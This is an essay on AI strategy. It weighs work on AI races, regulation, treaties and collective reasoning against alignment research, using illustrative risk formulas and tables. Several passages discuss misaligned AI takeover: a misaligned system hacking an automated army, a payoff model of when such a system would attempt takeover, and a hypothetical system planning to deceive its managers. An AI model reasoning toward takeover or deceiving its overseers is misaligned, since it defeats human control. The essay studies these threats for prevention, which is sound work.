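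Such an agreement can't wait until the danger is obvious, because the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Marsh adds that delay makes an agreement harder to verify, since there are more chips to find each year and China is building its own supply chain. He thinks the existential risk from AI or human takeover would be at most about half as high with an agreement as it would be if the US government raced for a lead. But he considers an agreement the least likely of his four plans. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was right to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

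The plan could also fail after countries have adopted it. Nate Soares, quoted by Zvi, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and carry on when they should stop. He would prefer a complete shutdown, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to order one. One commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that researchers will discover a method so efficient that dangerous AI no longer needs a huge data centre, in which case inspecting chips would stop working.

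The agreement might also collapse. Alexander mentions the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades but have now expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A critic discussed in *plan a by ai 2040* calls the result "dry tinder", because the countries would have spent years building data centres while holding back the AI that could make full use of them. If they then began to race, AI could improve much faster than it would have without the agreement. Someone replying in the same discussion doubts that speed is a major cause of the risk, and people would know more about alignment by then.

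The lower the risk of AI takeover without an agreement, the more reliable the agreement has to be to reduce that risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk is 5 per cent if the agreement holds and 50 per cent if it collapses. If the risk without an agreement is 30 per cent, signing reduces it as long as the chance of collapse is below about 56 per cent. If the risk without an agreement is only 10 per cent, the chance of collapse has to be below about 11 per cent. Someone who thinks takeover is fairly unlikely without an agreement therefore has good reason to be wary of a fragile one.

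### When strong governments add to the danger

A capable government might use its strength to race. In Marsh's Plan B, the United States tries to get at least a year ahead, sabotages projects that won't cooperate, including Chinese ones, and then uses its lead to work on alignment. China might respond with force. Leaders could also claim that they need to keep the best models to themselves for strategic reasons, and that openness would slow the country down. Marsh thinks Plan B is better than leaving everything to the companies, but much worse than an agreement.

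Hiring more experts could make government officials more capable, but Marsh acknowledges that it might also make bad regulation more likely or help the president's administration take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor drawback because the United States is still fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. A reader of *AI 2040* was less reassured and asked why the government in the scenario doesn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal means and strong political reasons to do so.

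*AI 2040* tries to guard against this. *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, by one of the plan's co-authors, responds to worries about authoritarian government by pointing out that the plan leaves advanced AI with more companies in more countries and lets the public see more of what those companies are doing. Inspectors who can locate every large group of chips would still be useful to a government that wanted to suppress its rivals.

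In AI development, a power to refuse is less dangerous than a power to command. A board that can only block a training run can't order a company to build a weapon or win a race, though it could still favour one company by blocking the others. A government that owns an AI project can do all of these things. Kelsey used a power to refuse in the thalidomide case, where she could keep a drug off the market but couldn't make anyone produce one.

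A regulator can also come to serve the companies it oversees. It has to hire people who understand advanced AI, and Marsh notes that the government pays them much less than they could earn elsewhere. Some people who want to advise on AI policy are also trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it is aligned. Marsh warns against hiring only people who share the administration's views, since they are less likely to tell it when it is wrong.

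### Institutions that act too late

Even a good regulator may be too slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. Alexander thinks that AI could go from fairly ordinary to superintelligent within a year or two, and that even a nimble, competent government would struggle to respond in that time.

In Gan's main example, AI gets halfway through the takeoff in about 15 months and finishes the other half in three. He assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. A regulator that noticed the problem at the halfway point and took four months to investigate would report after the takeoff was over. But takeoff may be slower. The AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than several years.

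A slow regulator is less dangerous if companies must wait for its approval. If they can go ahead unless it objects, dangerous systems can get through before it acts. Requiring approval holds those systems back, but it also delays safe ones. Congress accepted such delays for drugs in 1962. For AI, an approval requirement would have to cover training and internal use and take effect before takeoff began. The government would also have to keep enforcing it when officials believed a foreign rival was only months behind.

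## How much the causal link changes priorities

Easing an AI race, improving collective reasoning and strengthening regulators could each make AI takeover less likely, as could alignment research. Money and time spent on one can't be spent on the others, so choosing between them requires some way of comparing what they achieve.

Let *p* be the probability of takeover, and *C* what takeover would cost, which is the difference in value between a future without it and a future with it. Suppose a project lowers the probability by Δ*p* and makes futures without takeover better by an amount *B*. The project is then worth about

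Δ*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *B*

Here Δ*p* × *C* is the project's prevention value, and (1 − *p*) × *B* is its improvement value.

In an invented example, takeover would destroy 100 units of value. An effort to ease the race between AI companies lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point and makes futures without takeover 2 units better, perhaps because they contain fewer wars. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, the prevention value is 1 unit and the improvement value is 1.8. If the risk starts at 90 per cent and the effort still lowers it by one point, the prevention value is still 1, but the improvement value falls to 0.2.

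The sceptical argument reduces only the improvement value. Under the takeover premise, improvements have no value after a takeover, which is why the formula multiplies *B* by 1 − *p*. Under the delegation premise, aligned superintelligence would bring about most improvements anyway, which makes *B* small. Neither premise gives a reason to think that Δ*p* is zero. The takeover premise also increases the prevention value, because *C* is larger the more a takeover would destroy.

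Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a similar formula. It multiplies the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best feasible future. With its illustrative figures of 80 per cent and 10 per cent, making the future one percentage point better adds eight times as much value as raising the chance of survival by one point. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* adds that raising the 10 per cent to 12.5 would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

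These comparisons change a lot for a pessimist. If the chance of survival is 10 per cent, which is roughly Colbourn's view, rather than 80 per cent, a percentage point of either is worth the same.

### What Moorhouse's comparison leaves out

Moorhouse compared someone who puts the risk of takeover at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 1 per cent. If work on takeover and work on other challenges are equally tractable and neglected, he reasoned, the first person should consider work on takeover 60 times as important as the second does. Work on other challenges matters only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent, so the first should consider that work about 0.4 times as important as the second does.

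So even a fairly extreme disagreement about the risk reduces the importance of the other work by only a bit more than half. This is a good reply to someone who puts the risk at 60 per cent and wants to drop that work entirely. It is a much weaker reply to Colbourn, because the same calculation leaves the work with a tenth of its importance at a risk of 90 per cent, and a hundredth at 99 per cent.

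The comparison also assumes that every project addresses either takeover or something else. An effort to ease a race would count as something else, so only its improvement value would be included. Adding its prevention value could make the project much more attractive to the person who puts the risk of takeover at 60 per cent, but how much more depends on how far the project can lower a risk that large.

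### The same push at different levels of risk

No project can cut a 1 per cent risk of AI takeover by five percentage points. A 99 per cent risk may be just as hard to reduce, because it probably has several separate causes, and a project that deals with one leaves the others in place.

One way to represent this is with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the probability of takeover is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a risk of 50 per cent means odds of 1, and a risk of 95 per cent means odds of 19. Lowering the log-odds by 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 0.82, whatever the starting odds.

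The table shows what this push of 0.2 does to different risks. It is an illustration, because nobody has measured the push that any project gives. For a sense of scale, the estimates of 7 and 75 per cent for Greenblatt's Plans A and E are 3.7 apart in log-odds, so 0.2 is about a twentieth of that gap. The last column is for a different project that has no effect on takeover but makes futures without takeover better by 5 units. Since takeover loses 100 units of value, each percentage point off the risk is worth one unit, so the last two columns are directly comparable.

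| Risk before | Risk after a push of 0.2 | Points removed | Value of improving futures without takeover by 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 45.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 94.0% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.2 | 0.05 |

An intervention of a given strength, whether a treaty or alignment research, reduces the risk most when the risk is in the middle of the range. Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent can't consistently dismiss work on races because it would remove only a fifth of a percentage point, and then recommend an equally strong intervention in alignment research.

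At high risk the improvement value also shrinks, but in this model not much faster than the prevention value. The push is worth twice as much as the improvement at 50 per cent risk and 4.4 times as much at 99 per cent. Extreme pessimism therefore strengthens the case for concentrating on takeover much less than one might expect, because the futures in which alignment research makes the difference are rare too.

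Moorhouse's comparison gives a very different result. It implies that a given amount of work removes the same share of the risk however high the risk is. On that assumption, the advantage of takeover work grows 99-fold as the risk rises from 50 to 99 per cent. This seems to overstate that advantage when the risk is very high, because a project that removed a tenth of a 99 per cent risk would raise the chance of avoiding takeover from 1 per cent to almost 11 per cent.

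A project still reduces risk most when the risk is middling if we model its effect as a cut in the total hazard instead of a change in log-odds. Cutting the hazard by a tenth would remove 0.1 percentage points from a risk of 1 per cent, 3.6 points from 50 per cent and 1.7 points from 95 per cent.

How much the push reduces the risk depends on what an estimate of 50 per cent means. Someone might give that figure because they can't tell whether alignment is fairly easy, with a takeover risk of 1 per cent, or nearly impossible, with a risk of 99 per cent. In either case, the push would remove about 0.2 percentage points instead of 5. The push is worth most to someone who thinks the outcome really could go either way, depending on what people do.

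Yudkowsky has proposed judging projects by how far they raise humanity's log-odds of survival, partly to give people something to aim for when the probability barely moves. Log-odds are less suited to measuring a project's value. In one commenter's example, an equal chance of either 0.1 or 1 per cent survival gives a 0.55 per cent chance overall, which is better than a known 0.5 per cent chance, but averaging the log-odds would rank it as worse. The formula therefore counts percentage points of risk, and log-odds serve only to estimate how many points a project removes.

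The two people in Moorhouse's comparison might place about the same value on a project that both reduces takeover risk and improves futures without takeover. Suppose an agreement to ease the race gives a push of 0.05 and improves futures without takeover by 2 units. For the person at 60 per cent, the prevention value is 1.2 and the improvement value is 0.8. For the person at 1 per cent, they are 0.05 and 1.98, so the total is about 2 for each person. Other numbers would give unequal totals, but the person at 60 per cent always has the higher prevention value and the lower improvement value, so the two differences partly cancel out.

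*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid catastrophe, and finds that reducing the risk is worth the investment even if the probability is low. The US government values saving one life at about $10 million. From that figure, Forethought roughly calculates that Americans together would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. But someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 1 per cent already has good reason to work on the other challenges, apart from their effect on takeover, so the causal link changes that person's priorities much less than those of people with middling or high estimates.

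### Futures that narrowly avoid takeover

So far, *C* has been the same in every future. In fact, preventing a takeover is worth less if the future it saves would have been a bad one anyway. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Risk of existential catastrophe | Value of the future if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 19% of the best feasible |
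| Badly run world | 38% | 1% of the best feasible |

If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth, on average, only 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one, compared with an average of 10 per cent across both worlds. This makes prevention about a fifth as valuable as the 10 per cent average would suggest.

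The same numbers support work to make the world better run. Removing all the risk from the badly run world would make its future 1.6 times as valuable. Turning it into the well-run world would make its future 30 times as valuable, because the risk would be lower and what follows would be better. Forethought doesn't claim that any particular project could do this, and its example gives only a correlation between bad management and high risk. But if careless institutions cause some of the risk, as the history of drug regulation might suggest, then work on institutions would have an advantage over a purely technical fix for alignment, because it would improve what follows as well as lower the risk.

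*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival Is Unlikely I* argues that high risk creates other difficulties for improvement value. If survival is likely, most futures in which people survive are ordinary, and existing knowledge is some guide to what would help. If survival is unlikely, that knowledge is less useful, because something strange has probably happened in the futures where people survive. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres, a small group seized power with AI, or civilisation collapsed.

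A project that would help in one of these futures may do harm in another. The essay gives the example of shifting power from AI companies to governments. This was probably good if humanity survived because governments were unusually sensible, but probably bad if it survived because they blundered into a nuclear war that stopped AI development. A large disruption could also wipe out what a project had achieved. For example, a carefully drafted law on AI agents would do little good after the state that passed it collapsed.

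Improvement value therefore probably shrinks faster at very high risk than the table suggests. The essay concludes that people who think survival is unlikely shouldn't focus on improving futures in which humanity survives. Its reasons apply much less to prevention value, because a project that prevents takeover has to work beforehand, while the world is still fairly familiar.

### Which challenges affect takeover

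The causal link raises the priority of some challenges on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list much more than others. The table below gives a judgement of how plausibly each challenge affects the probability of takeover, based on the evidence about races, power and collective reasoning, and on MacAskill and Moorhouse's descriptions of the other challenges.

| Challenge | Possible effect on takeover | Likely direction |
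|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Developers move faster and do less safety work | Raises the risk |
| Damage to collective reasoning | Decision-makers miss or disbelieve warnings | Raises the risk, mainly through insiders |
| Power concentration | Fewer developers race, but fewer people can object | Disputed |
| Destructive weapons | A misaligned system has more to seize, and a war could speed up deployment | Mixed, probably raises the risk |
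| AI agents and digital minds | Rights give AI systems less reason to seize power, but more means | Mixed |
| Value lock-in | Binding commitments could enforce a treaty or entrench a bad system | Mixed |
| Abundance | Richer societies may take fewer risks | Lowers the risk if the wealth comes early enough |
| Space governance | Resources in space make winning the race more valuable | Weak |

Competition and collective reasoning are the top priorities because both directly affect the decision to run a dangerous system. Improving collective reasoning would also be very valuable because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to help with most of the other challenges. Whether concentrated power raises or lowers takeover risk depends so much on who is in charge that the causal link alone doesn't make it a higher priority.

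Weapons could matter for takeover because a misaligned system wouldn't have to build an army if it could hack one. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. They warn that an enemy who hacked an automated army would gain control of it as well as disabling it, and a misaligned AI could do the same. Some defences, such as stocks of protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, would help against an engineered pathogen whether a terrorist or an AI had released it, but they wouldn't help against a system that took control without killing anyone.

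The causal link is hardest to judge for digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems might be given the right to own property, make contracts and sue humans. A system that can pursue its goals openly has less to gain from a takeover. Suppose a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and an ordinary life under human control at 0.05. It would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 5 per cent. If legal rights raised the value of ordinary life to 0.3, the chance would have to be above 30 per cent.

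But a system with property and legal standing would also be more likely to succeed at a takeover. The rights would still prevent an attempt if they raised its chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent, but not if they raised it to 40 per cent. Concern for the welfare of AI systems could also restrict some methods researchers use to align and control them. And a system that wanted all resources would have little interest in a modest legal income. At this stage, research into which rights would help seems more useful than campaigning for rights.

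Abundance might reduce the risk because people tend to spend more on safety as they get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think society would be more cautious if it received more of the wealth from advanced AI before AI became catastrophically dangerous. When Colbourn asked whether this would require a pause, Moorhouse agreed that a pause could make it more likely, but said that stopping the most advanced models might also block much of the wealth. So whether abundance reduces the risk also depends partly on controlling the race.

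Space governance probably has the weakest link to AI takeover. If a country could gain lasting dominance by taking resources in space, a treaty that prevented this would make winning the AI race less valuable. But in the example based on Tan's model, a developer who gains 5 from a working AI keeps racing until the gain falls to about 1.1, so the treaty would have to remove almost four fifths of the gain to stop the race. Forethought adds that deep space governance comes late enough for AI to do much of the work, so early effort is more likely to turn out irrelevant. The sceptical argument is therefore still a fairly good reason for a pessimist not to work on space law.

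### If alignment is close to impossible

Colbourn thinks only a halt to superintelligence can prevent takeover, and a halt would make other preparations redundant because most of the challenges wouldn't arise. He therefore rejects the view that a high estimate of takeover risk merely lowers the value of other work. Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly pessimistic about building superintelligence with current methods.

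If they are right, alignment research would do very little to prevent a takeover. A project that lowered the log-odds by 0.2 would reduce a risk of 99.9 per cent by only about 0.02 percentage points. But governments would still have to bring about a halt, and races and poor reasoning would make that harder.

In Yudkowsky's account of how things go wrong, people can't solve alignment, but poor reasoning and competition keep them building. He imagines a researcher who warns the managers of an AI project that its system might be planning to deceive them. The managers carry on, partly because they aren't certain the warning is right and partly because other projects are close behind. He adds that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

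Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has similar priorities. It was for years best known for technical research on alignment, but in its 2024 strategy update it wrote that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on, with communications mainly supporting policy. Both kinds of work try to influence what people believe and what governments agree to do.

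Soares would prefer a complete shutdown to the AI Futures Project's slower plan. According to Zvi, the Project sympathises with a shutdown but doubts that it would last. It expects an agreement to be more stable if AI keeps advancing slowly and people receive a share of the gains. The two sides therefore disagree about how long governments could keep such an agreement going.

If superintelligence is nearly impossible to align, fewer kinds of work would help. If nobody can align it, slowing a race by six months only postpones takeover by six months, unless people use the time to arrange a halt. Persuading companies to spend more on safety tests would help only if bad results led someone to stop development. Agreements that rivals can verify and evidence that convinces political leaders would matter more than they would if alignment were easier. Colbourn is right that a lasting halt would make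 many of the remaining challenges less urgent.

### Takeover work under another name

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that slowing a race is work on preventing takeover. On this view, the original argument was right that only takeover matters, and wrong only in how it classified some of the work.

This is a fair point about words, but it no longer supports the conclusion that alignment is the only challenge anyone needs to prepare for. The original argument would justify funding only technical researchers, while the revised one would also justify funding treaty negotiators, auditors and security engineers.

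Many people who worry mainly about takeover already work this way. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is the president of Anthropic, has described a "playbook" of four kinds of work against misaligned AI, and alignment research is only one of them. The others are these:

- Standards and monitoring could start with a voluntary rule. For example, a company might agree not to deploy a system that could copy itself and survive on its own without strong evidence of security and alignment. Companies that refused to sign might find it harder to attract staff and customers, and governments could later turn the rule into law.
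- A careful AI company that kept up with its rivals could pay for safety research and develop practices for others to copy. If it gained a lead of several months, it could use its own AI to work on alignment.
- Better information security could make it take months to steal a dangerous model, which would protect a careful developer's lead.

Karnofsky acknowledges problems with each. Companies can get around vague standards, and strict standards may slow only the companies that obey them. He considers supporting an AI company the riskiest, because a company can always find a reason to go faster now to do good later. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which shows that the worry about voluntary commitments was reasonable.

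Classifying a project as takeover prevention can still affect how people do the work. Someone who wants to improve collective reasoning for its own sake might concentrate on voters and the news media. Someone who wants to prevent takeover would get more from helping the staff, directors and regulators of AI companies, because they are closer to the relevant decisions. A funder who cares about both goals should add the two benefits together, because counting only the effect on takeover would undervalue the project.

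### Whether direct work does more

Suppose a million pounds spent on work on races reduces takeover risk, but the same amount spent on alignment research reduces it twice as much. A funder who cared only about takeover should choose alignment research.

Direct work seems to have an advantage. As Forethought points out, a single company or foundation can invest in alignment research without anyone else's agreement, whereas many improvements to how society handles AI need regulation, often at an international level. New fields also take years to become useful, as AI safety and AI governance did, and superintelligence may arrive before a newer field has developed.

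Improvement value can make up for a weaker effect on takeover. Suppose alignment research gives a push of 0.2 and does nothing else, while an equally expensive project on races gives a push of 0.1 and also makes futures without takeover better. Using the same scale of 100 units, the two projects are equally good when this improvement is:

- 0.9 units, if the risk of takeover is 10 per cent;
- 5 units, if it is 50 per cent;
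- 11 units, if it is 95 per cent.

An agreement that prevented a war between nuclear powers could plausibly be worth 5 units. An 11-unit improvement is a lot to expect from one project, so the efficiency objection is much stronger at very high risk.

The two kinds of work may also depend on each other, since alignment research is worth less if developers are unlikely to take the time to apply it. In another invented example, humanity avoids takeover only if researchers find a way to align superintelligence, which has a 50 per cent chance, and the leading developer then takes the time to use it, which has a 40 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding takeover is therefore 20 per cent. Making the discovery 10 percentage points more likely adds 4 points to that chance, and making the developer 10 points more likely to use the method adds 5. If the developer had only a 10 per cent chance of using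 the method, the same improvement in research would add just 1 point.

The first people to work on a problem also tend to achieve more than those who join later. If progress depends on the logarithm of total effort, as Forethought assumes when discussing tractability, an extra pound does a tenth as much good in a field that already has ten times the money. Forethought guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival. That figure doesn't compare alignment research with work on races, much of which is also work on survival. A funder would have to estimate how crowded each area is before using this argument.

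Finally, people differ in what they are good at. An experienced diplomat would probably do more to reduce takeover risk by working on an agreement with China than by retraining as a machine learning researcher. Karnofsky thinks most people can reasonably choose among the items in his playbook by personal fit. Fit matters less for money, which funders can move between areas quite easily.

### Work that makes things worse

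In the formula, projects that increase takeover risk have a negative prevention value. A badly designed merger of AI projects, a partial release of secret research, and rights that gave AI systems too much power could each increase that risk.

Doubt about whether a project would help or harm sharply reduces its expected effect. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the log-odds of takeover by 0.2 and a 40 per cent chance of raising them by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, a fifth of what the project's supporters hope for. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected reduction would be zero. In both cases, an alignment project that lowered the log-odds by only 0.05, with no serious risk of backfiring, would do more in expectation to prevent takeover.

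Projects that deliberately change how fast AI develops or who controls it carry a greater risk of backfiring than alignment research, though alignment research can also backfire, for instance by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up some AI progress now could stretch out the later period of very rapid change. For example, improving algorithms early would leave fewer improvements for AI to find once it could do research itself. Colbourn called this "a terrible and reckless idea", because nobody knows how capable AI has to be before it can start rapidly improving itself. Moorhouse agreed that the idea would be reckless if it accidentally made rapid self-improvement start sooner, and said that developers should measure and report how close they are to that point.

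A project's supporters may also be unable to reverse it once they discover that it does harm. A foundation can end an audit programme that gives companies false confidence, and governments can withdraw from a treaty, but a company can't take back an algorithm it has published. A government that has put all its country's AI development under one leader may find that he refuses to give up control.
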